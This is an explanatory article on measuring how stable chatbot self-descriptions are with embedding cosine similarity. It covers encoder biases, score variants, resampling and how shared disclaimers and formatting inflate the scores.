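# Measuring the stability of AI self-descriptions with embedding similarity

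## What the similarity score is meant to show

A self-description is text that a chatbot produces, when asked, about what it is, what it can do, or what, if anything, it feels or experiences. The same question can produce a different self-description each time, because chatbots built on large language models generate text partly by chance. Researchers want to know how stable these self-descriptions are, meaning how far repeated answers to the same question contain the same claims, whether or not the claims are true. A common way to measure stability is to turn each answer into a list of numbers and compute how similar the lists are.

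Suppose a researcher opens twenty fresh conversations with a chatbot, so that it cannot copy an earlier answer, and asks in each one whether it has feelings. Most of the answers deny having feelings, a few hedge, and one mentions something like curiosity. They range from a single line to three paragraphs. A person could read and judge the 190 pairs that twenty answers make. With fifty questions and ten models there would be 95,000 pairs, so the researcher wants a computer to produce one number per question.

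Balani and Panda (2026), in *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, asked a Gemini model twelve questions, each in thirty fresh conversations. They had a language model summarize each answer in a short statement, then averaged the similarity of all 435 pairs of summaries for each question. Questions about the model's own experience, which followed a prompt telling it to attend to its own processing, averaged 0.657. Philosophical questions, such as whether free will exists, averaged 0.808, and questions with a checkable answer averaged 0.895. Prestes (2026), in *Simulated Selfhood in LLMs*, used the same kind of score on answers from five small open models. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, used it on self-reports of five adjectives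 each.

We need to know where the scores come from before we can read 0.895 as "very stable" and 0.657 as "rather less stable".

### Why not just count shared words?

The simplest measure of agreement to compute is word overlap, which is the number of different words two answers share divided by the number of different words they use between them. The answers "I do not have feelings" and "Emotions are absent in a system like me" make much the same claim but share no words, so their overlap is 0. "I do have feelings" contradicts the first answer, but the two share four of their five different words, so their overlap is 0.8. Word overlap can therefore score a contradiction much higher than a paraphrase.

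Giving rare words more weight than common ones, as tf-idf does, helps only to a limited extent. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) tested tf-idf on 6,000 pairs of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. People had rated each pair from 0 to 5, and a high rating required similar claims backed by similar reasons, often in quite different words. The tf-idf ranking of the pairs correlated with the human ranking at 0.43, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Reimers and Gurevych's own method, which compares vectors, reached 0.74.

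That comparison slightly overstates how well the vectors do, since their method had trained on other pairs from the same three topics. When it trained on two topics and was tested on the third, the correlation dropped to 0.51. Two older vector methods that had no training on these arguments did worse than tf-idf, at 0.34 and 0.27. So how well vectors capture what a text claims depends mostly on the training.

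### What a sentence encoder does

A sentence encoder is a model that turns a text into a vector of fixed length, called an embedding. The encoder splits the text into short pieces, computes a vector for each piece that takes into account the surrounding pieces, and then usually averages these vectors. One popular encoder, E5-large, produces 1,024 numbers for any text up to its length limit. A computer can compare a one-line denial with a three-paragraph reflection because their embeddings have the same length.

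The practice of comparing whole passages this way goes back largely to Sentence-BERT. It built on BERT, a 2018 language model that scored the similarity of two sentences well, but only when it processed both together. Finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took about 50 million runs, or about 65 hours. With one embedding per sentence, the same search took about five seconds. BERT's raw output made poor embeddings, however. Across seven collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, its scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the human ratings, compared with 0.61 for averages of older, fixed word vectors. Reimers and Gurevych, who developed Sentence-BERT, raised the correlation to 0.75 by training BERT further.

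For that training they used about a million sentence pairs, each with a label recording whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. Two copies of the network, with identical weights, each turned one sentence of a pair into an embedding. A small classifier then guessed the label from the two embeddings and the difference between them, and its mistakes drove the adjustments to the network. In another version the training data came in threes: a sentence *a*, a similar sentence *p* and a dissimilar one *n*. The network paid a penalty of

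$$\max(\|s_a - s_p\| - \|s_a - s_n\| + 1,\ 0)$$

where *s* stands for a sentence's embedding and the bars measure distance. The penalty vanishes only once the dissimilar sentence lies at least one unit farther away than the similar one. Many later encoders use a relative of this called contrastive training, which pulls each text towards a matching partner and pushes it away from many other texts at once.

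Whoever assembles the training pairs decides what counts as "similar." In one of the data sets that Reimers and Gurevych used, two sentences counted as similar if they came from the same section of a Wikipedia article. In one pair, the first sentence was about the year a performer joined a BBC drama company, and the second was about media attention she received decades later. Both are about her career, but they have no claim in common. An encoder trained on such pairs learns to place texts on the same subject near each other, and texts can share a subject without agreeing.

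### Cosine similarity

Once every answer has an embedding, the researcher needs a number for how close two embeddings are. The usual choice is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching coordinates, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. For example, if *a* = (4, 3) and *b* = (3, 4), the top is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24, each vector has length 5, and the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling *a* to (8, 6) doesn't change the cosine, which depends only on direction. Two vectors in the same direction score 1, perpendicular ones such as (4, 3) and (−3, 4) score 0, and opposite ones score −1. Embeddings have hundreds of coordinates instead of two, but the arithmetic is the same. The raw score is the mean cosine over all pairs of repeated answers, with no correction.

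Some researchers report the score on a different scale. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), which applies this kind of score to repeated answers about H5N1 bird flu, adds 1 to the mean cosine and halves it, so that scores fall between 0 and 1. A cosine of 0.60 becomes 0.80. Readers who don't notice the rescaling will be misled if they compare the result with unscaled cosines from another study.

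### The same number from different encoders

A harder problem is that the same cosine similarity can mean different things with different encoders. With many encoders, two unrelated texts score far above the expected value of about 0 because all embeddings point in roughly the same direction.

The two-dimensional example shows how a shared component raises the similarity score. Adding (3, 3) to the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (4, 3) and (3, 4). This raises their cosine from 0 to 0.96 without making the parts that distinguish them any more alike.

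Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the average cosine between random pairs of texts for nineteen encoders, using sentences from seven standard data sets. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, did the same for three encoders on comments from two political forums on Reddit. A selection of their figures:

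| Encoder | Built for comparing texts? | Random pairs, standard data sets | Random pairs, Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base | yes | 0.016 | 0.111 |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | yes | 0.018 | – |
| BGE-base | yes | 0.316 | 0.520 |
| E5-large | yes | 0.696 | – |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | no | – | 0.924 |
| GPT-2 | no | 0.996 | – |

A raw score of 0.70 would be strong evidence of resemblance under all-MiniLM-L6, but two randomly chosen sentences score about that high under E5-large. Scores also depend on the material. BGE-base and all-mpnet-base both give higher scores on the Reddit comments, which is unsurprising because the comments are all about politics.

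The worst cases in the table are language models that were not trained to compare texts. Contrastive training tends to spread embeddings out, though *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) finds that recent encoders still differ in how evenly they spread them. E5-large's embeddings are crowded together despite contrastive training. In Hugging Face's *E5-large* model card, the developers tell users to expect cosines between about 0.7 and 1.0 and attribute this to a training setting called temperature (not the one that controls randomness in a chatbot's answers). Training divides each cosine by the temperature and then takes the exponential. At E5's temperature of 0.01, a match whose cosine is only 0.1 higher than a mismatch's gets about 22,000 times the weight. At 0.05, which a developer in the discussion thread *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*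 gives as the usual default, it gets about seven times the weight. At the lower temperature, small gaps are enough to separate matches from mismatches in training, so the scores can stay bunched together.

The E5 developers add that only the relative order of the scores matters, which is true for a search engine. Parupudi found that cosine ranks pairs about as well as any simple alternative on encoders that spread their variation over many directions, including E5-large. On encoders where a few directions hold most of the variation, such as GPT-2, cosine also ranks pairs less well. But a researcher who reports that a chatbot's self-descriptions score 0.85 is using the absolute value, which can mislead even with a good encoder if even its lowest scores are high.

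### Can the values be arbitrary?

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) raises a more radical doubt. It studies matrix factorization, a linear method that recommender systems use to learn one vector for each user and one for each item. The model predicts a user's interest in an item by multiplying the matching coordinates of their two vectors and adding the products.

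Rescaling the coordinates of a model's vectors can change the cosines between items without changing the model's predictions. Suppose film A has the vector (1, 1), film B has (1, −1) and a viewer has (3, 2). The predictions are 5 for film A and 1 for film B, and the cosine between the films is 0. If we triple the first coordinate of both films and divide the viewer's by three, the films become (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the viewer becomes (1, 2). The predictions are still 5 and 1, but the cosine between the films is now 0.8. Steck and his co-authors proved that under one common training objective, the data give no reason to prefer one such rescaling over another. In an extreme case, a permissible rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items 0. Under a second common objective the cosines are unique, though it remains open whether they are the best ones for judging similarity.

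The researchers proved this for linear models and illustrated it with simulated users and items. They did not measure any sentence encoder. They expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems, but that is a conjecture. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the more general point that any invertible linear change of coordinates preserves the information in a set of vectors but can change their cosines.

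Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the proof but disputes how widely it applies. He argues that coordinates can no longer be stretched freely if training itself keeps every vector at length one, and he says that sentence-transformers, the family of encoders that grew out of Sentence-BERT, are trained this way. That seems right for encoders trained contrastively on cosines. It fits the original 2019 recipe less well, because its classifier has its own adjustable weights, which could absorb a stretch just as the viewer's vector did above. Still, the cosines from that recipe tracked human ratings fairly well, so "arbitrary" is too strong a word for them. Bouhsine's defence also doesn't give the numbers a common scale. E5-large is trained on cosines and still puts random pairs near 0.7.

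### Sounding alike, agreeing, and being right

Even when the encoder works well, it helps to separate three questions about the twenty answers: whether they sound alike, whether they make the same claims, and whether those claims are true.

The similarity score is meant to be evidence of stability, which concerns only whether the claims in different answers match. The evidence is indirect because the encoder works on the whole text, including wording and layout. Two answers might open with the same polite sentence about being a language model, even though one goes on to deny any inner states and the other allows for "something like" emotions. Answers can also make the same claim in very different ways, such as a curt "No" and three careful paragraphs of denial. Balani and Panda acknowledge this gap in their own study, noting that cosine captures nearness in the embedding space, which is different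 from logical equivalence between claims.

The similarity score is no evidence that a self-description is true. A chatbot with no memory between conversations could say in all twenty of them that it remembers last week's chat, and its answers would be stable but false. A researcher can check that claim against how the system works. There is no agreed way to check claims about feelings, so it is tempting to treat consistency as a sign of accuracy. But a model that denies having feelings in all twenty conversations gives no better evidence about them than one that claims to have them every time.

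A high similarity score does not always mean that the answers make the same claims. Repeated answers from a chatbot tend to share stock disclaimers, such as "As an AI, I don't have feelings", and an assistant register, meaning the tone, hedging, politeness and layout typical of chat assistants. They are also often similar in length. These shared features can raise the score even when the claims differ. An encoder can also give two answers a high cosine similarity when one contradicts the other.

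## Collecting repeated answers and computing the score

A researcher asks the same question, worded identically, in multiple fresh conversations, runs each answer through a sentence encoder, and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. Several settings in this procedure can change the score even when the model stays the same, and papers often mention them only briefly.

### Collecting the answers

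The prompt's wording has to stay the same across runs because the score would otherwise mix two kinds of variation. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes sampling stability, across repeated runs of one prompt, from perturbation stability, across versions of a prompt that differ in seemingly irrelevant details. Suppose a researcher asks "Do you have feelings?" ten times and "Can you feel anything?" ten times, and pools the answers. A low average similarity could then come from chance or from the change in wording. To study both kinds of stability, the researcher needs to collect and score the answers to each wording separately.

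Each answer also needs a fresh conversation. Some chat products carry information over from one conversation to the next, so most researchers send their questions through an API, which lets one program call another. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) compared GPT-4o-mini's ratings of metaphors across two separate sessions. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 through the API, but at only 0.66 to 0.91 through the ordinary ChatGPT interface. These were numerical ratings, not self-descriptions, but a researcher who had recorded only the model's name could not have explained the gap.

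The system prompt, text that a developer places before the user's question, deserves the same care. A line such as "You are an AI without feelings" would make answers about feelings more alike. Prestes used no system prompt. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), which used Claude models to rate how far AI agents could take over various work tasks, documents its setup well. It quotes in full the one-line system prompt that replaced the interface's default. Each call contained a single task, with no tools or stored session, and a log recorded the interface version and the exact model identifier.

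The log should also include dates, because a company can change or retire a model during a study. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, left one OpenAI model out of their main analysis partly for this reason. OpenAI had announced the model's retirement two days before they began collecting answers, and users were reporting that it had become worse at following instructions.

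Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each word. Near 0, the model almost always picks the most likely next word, so repeated answers are nearly identical and the score is close to 1. Patwardhan, Vaidya and Kundu (2025), in *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs*, left deterministic models out of their plots because their perfect scores were uninformative. Lee and Park gave models Korean-language decision problems from student life and found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 lowered their similarity measure from 0.954 to 0.913 for ordinary free-form answers. (The drop in the raw score would be roughly twice as large, because they used a different formula, explained below.) Prestes also found that lower temperatures generally raised the score on self-descriptions. A temperature of 1.0, the default in many APIs, is a sensible choice for a study of what users normally see.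 Scores from different temperatures are not comparable.

### Answers that get cut off

Most APIs let researchers cap an answer's length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Prestes set the cap at 100 tokens, or roughly 75 English words. A chatbot that opens with two sentences of disclaimers could use up much of that before making a specific claim. The cap therefore gives extra weight to openings, which are often the most formulaic part of an answer, and makes the answers more equal in length. Both effects probably raise the score, though cutting an answer off mid-argument could also lower it.

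This problem is easy to detect because APIs return a code that shows why each answer ended. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, the study of questions about H5N1 bird flu, all 5,400 answers ended naturally.

Encoders also have a length limit, and many drop the excess text without an error message. By default, all-MiniLM-L6 processes only the first 256 tokens of a text and all-mpnet-base only the first 384. If two long answers start the same way and contradict each other only after the limit, their embeddings won't reflect the contradiction. The bird flu study used all-mpnet-base as its main encoder, on answers that averaged 1,586 tokens for GPT-5 and 827 for Gemini. GPT-5's count may include hidden reasoning, and the researchers deleted common words such as "the" before embedding, but a typical answer probably still exceeded the limit. The methods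 section does not describe splitting long answers, so the scores may mostly reflect how the answers began.

### The formula

Suppose there are *n* answers with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$, each scaled to length one. The cosine of two embeddings is then just their dot product, the top of the cosine fraction. The raw score is

$$S = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} e_i \cdot e_j$$

The condition *i* < *j* counts each pair once and excludes comparisons of an answer with itself. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (2025) computes the same score by averaging each answer's similarity to all the others, then averaging those averages. The per-answer averages also show which answer is least similar to the rest.

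There is another way to write *S*, which makes its main weakness easier to see. Let *m* be the mean of the embeddings, found by adding them up and dividing by *n*. The sum of the embeddings is then *nm*. If we take the dot product of this sum with itself, every embedding meets itself once, which contributes 1 each time, and meets every other embedding twice:

$$n^2\|m\|^2 = n + 2\sum_{i<j} e_i \cdot e_j$$

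Solving for the sum over pairs and dividing by *n*(*n* − 1) gives

$$S = \frac{n\|m\|^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

We can check the formula with the vectors (4, 3) and (3, 4) from the earlier example. Scaled to length one, they are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Their mean is (0.7, 0.7), which has a squared length of 0.98. The formula gives (2 × 0.98 − 1)/1 = 0.96, the same cosine as before.

The raw score *S* depends only on the number of answers and the length of their mean vector. Averaging tends to cancel the differences between answers and keeps what they share, so anything common to all the answers raises *S*, even if it is unrelated to their claims.

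Suppose that 70% of each embedding's squared length is a component shared by all the answers, which comes from the topic and stock phrases. The other 30% is perpendicular to it and reflects each answer's specific claims. If the specific parts are unrelated, with an average cosine of 0, the score is 0.70. If their average cosine is 0.5, the score is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85. With a shared component of only 10%, the same two cases would score 0.10 and 0.55.

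Neuroscientists use the same kind of average to find brain regions that respond alike in different people. *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation* (Nastase, Gazzola and colleagues, 2019) treats a listener's brain activity during a story as a mixture of a response common to all listeners, a personal response, and noise. The average correlation between listeners rises with the common response, which is what the neuroscientists want to measure, and is insensitive to the other two parts. In a set of self-descriptions, the common part includes repeated claims but also the subject of the question, the disclaimers, and whatever direction the encoder gives to every text, and *S* cannot separate them.

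### Variants of the score

Some papers report a different number under a similar name. Lee and Park, for example, compare each answer with the mean vector, or centroid, instead of with the other answers. For embeddings of length one, the average cosine with the centroid is exactly the centroid's length, so it follows from the raw score:

$$\|m\| = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)S}{n}}$$

This number is higher because each answer is part of the centroid. Ten unrelated answers, with a raw score of 0, still get a centroid score of 0.32. In one experiment, Lee and Park's ordinary free-form answers, ten per scenario, had a centroid score of 0.960, which corresponds to a raw score of about 0.91. The table converts raw scores to centroid scores and to scores rescaled by adding 1 and dividing by 2.

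| Raw score | Centroid score, 10 answers | Centroid score, 30 answers | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) proposed the rescaling to make scores for medical chatbots easier to interpret, and the bird flu study adopted it. The study's reported averages of 0.932 for GPT-5 and 0.968 for Gemini correspond to raw scores of 0.864 and 0.936, so rescaling halves the gap between the models. Rescaled scores also can't cover the full range from 0 to 1 that the rescaling suggests. The squared length of the mean vector can't be negative, so *S* can't fall below −1/(*n* − 1). With thirty answers, the lowest possible rescaled score is 0.48.

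Shyr and colleagues also use centroids to compare answers to different prompts. They average the embeddings of all the answers to each prompt, then take the cosines between these averages. The bird flu study did this with five versions of each question, reworded to call for different styles of reasoning. Oddly, GPT-5 appeared more consistent across the five versions (0.924 on the raw scale) than across repeated answers to the same question (0.864).

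The averaging could produce this result by itself. The cosine between two centroids equals the average cosine between individual answers from the two groups, divided by the lengths of both centroids, which are less than 1. If the answers to each version were about as similar to one another as the answers to the original question, each centroid would have a length of about 0.93. Individual answers to different versions would then have an average cosine of about 0.924 × 0.93², or 0.80, which is lower than 0.864, as one would expect. The study warns that averaging may raise the score and that readers shouldn't compare it with pairwise scores from other methods, but its finding about GPT-5 rests on such a comparison.

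Another variant compares only the first answer with the later ones. Prestes reports it beside the all-pairs score and calls it "diachronic continuity", which suggests change over time. But his models kept no memory between runs, so the first answer was just one draw among ten, and an unusual first answer lowers the whole score. Suppose nineteen of twenty answers have cosines of 0.9 with one another and 0.6 with the twentieth. The all-pairs score is 0.87 in any order, but the first-answer score is 0.88 if a typical answer comes first and 0.60 if the unusual one does. In Prestes's results, which average over 21 questions, the two scores never differ by more than 0.024 and neither is always higher, though the gap could be much larger for a single question.

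Patwardhan and colleagues count the pairs that exceed a similarity cut-off instead of averaging the similarities. For cosine similarity, the cut-off is 70%, 80% or 90%, depending on how strict the test is. They also apply cut-offs to three other measures of text similarity, and they count a model as consistent on a question if 80% of pairs pass. A fixed cosine cut-off works badly across encoders because many pairs of unrelated sentences would pass the 70% cut-off under E5-large. Counting also discards information, since a pair at 71% counts the same as a pair at 99% under that cut-off.

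The raw score is the best default because its expected value doesn't depend on the number of answers, it treats all answers alike, and readers can convert it to the centroid or rescaled version.

### How certain is the score?

Twenty answers make 190 pairs but only twenty independent observations. Each answer appears in nineteen pairs, so one strange answer lowers nineteen cosines. A researcher who treats the 190 cosines as independent will report far too much certainty.

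Suppose the 190 cosines have a standard deviation of 0.10. The usual formula for the standard error of a mean gives 0.10/√190, or about 0.007. But if half of the variance comes from some answers being more typical than others, and the other half is specific to individual pairs, the correct standard error is about 0.023, three times as large. *Inter-subject synchrony as an index of functional specialization in early childhood* deals with the same problem in pairs made from 67 people. Its statistical model gives each person their own effect, which applies to every pair that includes them.

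A simpler solution is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data already collected. The important point is to draw answers and not pairs:

1. Draw twenty answers at random from the original twenty, putting each one back after it is drawn.
2. Average the cosines over all pairs in the new sample, skipping any pair that consists of two copies of the same answer.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

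*Reduced synchronized brain activity in schizophrenia during viewing of comedy movies* resampled this way with 29 participants, who form 406 pairs. For each resample, it drew participants and recomputed the median correlation.

The rule about copies matters because drawing with replacement produces many duplicates, and a bootstrap sample of twenty contains only about thirteen different answers on average. A copy paired with its original has a cosine of 1, which is no evidence that the model repeats itself. Including these pairs raises the average score from *S* to *S* + (1 − *S*)/*n*. A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.62 with twenty answers and 0.64 with ten, so the whole interval is too high. Pairs of a copy and a different answer should be kept.

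Resampling answers shows how much the score might change if the researcher asked the same questions again, but not how much it might change with different questions about the same subject. A claim about a model's self-descriptions in general needs to account for both. When there are several questions, the usual remedy is to draw questions with replacement, then draw answers within each chosen question. If two models answer the same questions, each round should use the same draw of questions for both, so that a hard question doesn't count against only one of them.

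*Tuft Dendrite Spikes Are Accompanied by Selective Input From Distinct Functional Networks*, a study of connections between neurons, uses a similar two-level procedure. It resamples recording sessions, then pairs connections, with each connection in at most one pair. Applied to self-descriptions, the second step would split twenty answers into ten pairs, average the ten cosine similarities, and repeat with new random splits.

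The bird flu study resampled only its fifteen question scores. This is reasonable for an overall average, since each question's score already includes the chance variation in its answers. But it gives no interval for an individual question, such as the one where GPT-5 had its lowest rescaled score, 0.87.

### Choosing an encoder

The encoder should be one trained to compare texts. It should give random pairs low scores, handle the language of the answers, and have an input limit longer than most of the answers. Some encoders also need a particular instruction or prefix. E5-large, for instance, expects "query:" before each text in a comparison like this one. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) used three encoders with different architectures to compare the reasons chatbots gave for their judgments. It ran each encoder with the setting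 its model card specifies for text similarity, and found that its conclusions did not depend on the measure.

The choice of encoder can change a study's conclusion. Lee and Park tested whether models answer more consistently if they must first separate facts, assumptions and emotions. Consistency clearly improved when measured with a multilingual encoder. The effect disappeared with a MiniLM encoder, which Lee and Park attribute to that encoder giving nearly all the Korean texts very high scores.

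The bird flu study ran its analysis with four encoders and measured how well they agreed on which questions got more consistent answers. The agreement statistic, which is 1 when all the encoders give identical scores, was 0.94 for GPT-5 and 0.71 for Gemini. These figures describe the reliability of the four encoders' average. The reliability of a single encoder is about 0.80 for GPT-5 but only 0.38 for Gemini, so a one-encoder ranking of questions by how consistently Gemini answers them would be quite unreliable.

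It therefore makes sense to report scores from at least two encoders from different families, and choose the main encoder before seeing any scores. The results should appear side by side, because averaging scores from E5-large and all-mpnet-base would mix two different scales. If both encoders rank the models or questions in the same order, the ranking is less likely to be a quirk of one encoder. They could still agree for the wrong reason, since both respond to features such as shared wording.

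## How shared disclaimers, format and tone raise the score

Anything common to all the answers raises the score, so if a chatbot opens every answer with the same two sentences, its claims will seem more stable than they are. A simple model shows how large this effect is and why the repetition can hide real differences between chatbots.

### A model of the shared part

The earlier example, in which the answers shared 70% of each embedding's squared length, is one case of a general formula. Write each embedding, scaled to length one, as a shared part plus a perpendicular part for the answer's specific claims:

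$$e_i = a\,u + \sqrt{1-a^2}\;v_i$$

Here *u* is the shared direction and $v_i$ is the content direction of answer *i*, both of length one. In the dot product of two such embeddings, the shared parts contribute *a*² and the content parts contribute (1 − *a*²) times their own cosine, *c*. The cross terms vanish because the parts are perpendicular, which leaves

$$\cos(e_i, e_j) = a^2 + (1 - a^2)\,c$$

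The number *a*² is the weight of the shared part. At *a*² = 0.6, two answers with unrelated content score 0.60, and two answers whose contents have a similarity of 0.5 score 0.80.

Shared disclaimers, format and tone also shrink the differences between scores, because the formula multiplies every difference in content similarity by 1 − *a*². For example, content similarities of 0.2 and 0.7 produce scores of 0.68 and 0.88, so a gap of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

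This distorts comparisons mainly when *a*² differs between chatbots. Suppose chatbot A uses a long disclaimer, so that its *a*² is 0.6, and its content similarity is 0.4. Chatbot B uses less stock wording, so its *a*² is 0.3, and its content similarity is 0.6. A scores 0.76 and B scores 0.72, even though A's claims are less stable.

Part of *a*² comes from the encoder. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, averaged the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each of many encoders. If unrelated texts had nothing in common, the average would be close to zero. Its length was 0.19 for all-MiniLM-L6, 0.59 for BGE-base and 0.85 for an instruction-following version of E5-large. The square of this length is the expected cosine between two unrelated sentences, which gives 0.04, 0.35 and 0.72. These values are close to the scores that Parupudi measured for random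 pairs. The average vector barely changed across languages and prompts, so it seems to come from the encoder rather than the texts. The rest of *a*² comes from the answers' common subject, stock sentences and layout.

Real encoders only approximate this model because they process all the words of a text together, so a disclaimer could change the embedding of everything around it. Still, adding vectors describes longer texts fairly well. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (Lee, Goel and Ramchandran, 2024) modeled the embedding of a whole document as a weighted sum of its sentence embeddings. Across eight encoders and five collections of texts, the best weighted sum accounted for 88% of the variation on average.

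The assumption of perpendicular parts is harder to justify. "As an AI, I don't have feelings" overlaps with the rest of an answer about feelings because both are about the same subject. The weight also differs between answers, since a fifteen-word disclaimer is most of a one-line reply but very little of a full page. The model's numbers are therefore illustrations, not estimates for any particular chatbot.

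### When JSON looked like consistency

Lee and Park provide the clearest measurement of a shared component, in experiments on decision problems where models had to separate facts, assumptions and emotions before deciding. The full prompt also made the models answer in JSON, a data format that surrounds each piece of text with labels, braces and quotation marks, so any gain in consistency could have come from the format.

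The experiment varied the two possible causes independently to separate their effects. Twelve models from four companies answered eight problems ten times in each of four conditions, for 3,840 answers. The scores below compare each answer with the centroid. The last column converts them to approximate raw scores.

| Condition | Centroid score | Approximate raw score |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, no reasoning structure | 0.960 | 0.91 |
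| JSON, no reasoning structure | 0.977 | 0.95 |
| Free text with reasoning structure | 0.981 | 0.96 |
| JSON with reasoning structure | 0.985 | 0.97 |

JSON alone seemed to help a great deal. Lee and Park express the difference as Hedges' *g*, which measures a gap in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect. The effect of JSON was 1.875. (The scores differed little from model to model, so even a rise of 0.017 was nearly two standard deviations.)

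Lee and Park then removed the JSON labels and punctuation from the answers, embedded the remaining text, and computed the scores again. The effect of JSON was now statistically indistinguishable from zero (*g* = −0.20), while the effect of the reasoning structure fell only from 2.64 to 2.24. Asking for JSON had apparently raised the original scores by adding the same labels and punctuation to every answer, without making the content more alike.

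The rise from 0.960 to 0.977 looks trivial, but this is because the answers were already so similar. Suppose a template adds a new shared part with weight *w*, perpendicular to everything else. A raw score of *S* then becomes

$$S' = w + (1 - w)\,S$$

Raising the score from 0.91 to 0.95 requires a *w* of about 0.4. The same template would raise a set of answers from 0.30 to 0.58. Self-descriptions often start well below 0.91, so a shared template of similar weight would inflate their score much more.

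The experiment is less conclusive about the reasoning structure. Answers in the third condition were free text, so there was little or no JSON to remove. If the models wrote headings such as "Facts" and "Assumptions", those headings stayed in the text and could account for some of the remaining effect.

In a follow-up experiment, Lee and Park gave the models three kinds of JSON template. One had irrelevant slots, such as color, animal and weather, one used meaningless symbols as labels, and one had slots for things like time, place and participant. All three raised the centroid score from 0.952 to about 0.962. Lee and Park concluded that having any such structure supplies about 45% of their method's total improvement. But they computed these scores on the full output, including labels and punctuation, so the gain could be the same artifact they had just found.

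The time-and-place template made the texts more alike but the decisions in them less stable. Lee and Park found that a model's chosen action differed between matched trials 42% of the time with the template, up from 8%.

### From labels to sentences

These were decision problems in Korean, and few chatbots describe themselves in JSON. Disclaimers could plausibly work the same way, because they also repeat nearly word for word from answer to answer, but this is an inference.

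Some direct evidence suggests that repeated prose strongly affects encoders' similarity scores. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, took 8,327 short texts and had a language model write two variants of each. One was a near-copy with a single fact changed, such as beryllium in place of magnesium. The other kept the facts but changed the wording and style. With a small general-purpose encoder, the near-copies had an average cosine similarity of 0.992 with the originals, compared with 0.827 for the rewrites. The near-copy scored higher than the rewrite in 99.6% of cases.

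Length explains part of the gap, since across the whole data set the rewrites averaged 574 words and the originals 116. But in the quarter of cases where the rewrite had grown least, the near-copies still scored 0.12 higher. So when two answers share most of their words, changing a claim may barely lower the similarity score.

*A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025) describes a way to use this tendency to find boilerplate in official documents. The method embeds a document and looks up its nearest neighbors by cosine similarity. A dense cluster of neighbors suggests that the document follows an administrative template, partly because documents from one template tend to mention the same organizations and statutes. A dense cluster of AI self-descriptions could likewise result from a shared template rather than a stable set of claims.

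### Does a shared tone raise the score?

An assistant's polite, careful tone is harder to assess than a disclaimer because it has no fixed wording. Whether it raises the score depends on how much an encoder trained on meaning also captures style, and the evidence on this is mixed.

In *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025) ran a test that resembles comparing AI self-descriptions. They took 73 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one story about a bus journey in many styles, and had GPT-4o rewrite them all in one terse newspaper style. If a shared style pulls embeddings together, the rewritten passages should be closer to their centroid than the originals are to theirs.

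This happened with eight of twelve encoders in French but only five in English, where six showed a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction. However, the English prompt also required GPT-4o to use fewer than 30 words, so that comparison doesn't separate the effect of style from that of length.

A second comparison gave more consistent results. It used 73 short news items by Félix Fénéon, which cover many subjects in one style, and versions that GPT-4o had rewritten in varied styles. The rewritten versions were more spread out than the originals with all twelve encoders in both languages. Changing the subject usually mattered more than changing the style. Icard and colleagues measured distances after reducing the embeddings to two dimensions, so these results can't be converted into points on the cosine scale.

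Other work suggests that style has little influence on cosines. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) assembled 96 data sets to test how well embeddings capture style, and general-purpose encoders did badly. One task requires matching texts by style despite a distractor on the same subject. The encoder all-mpnet-base got 15% right, against 44% for the best style encoder. A top-ranked general-purpose encoder with eight billion parameters scored lower overall than a plain count of short character and word sequences.

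The embeddings still contain stylistic information. Rivera Soto and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read linguistic features from the embeddings. For each feature, the classifier assigned a text to one of five equally common ranges. It was right 43% to 49% of the time with the three general-purpose encoders in their main results, compared with 20% for guessing. But this stylistic information affects the cosine much less than content does.

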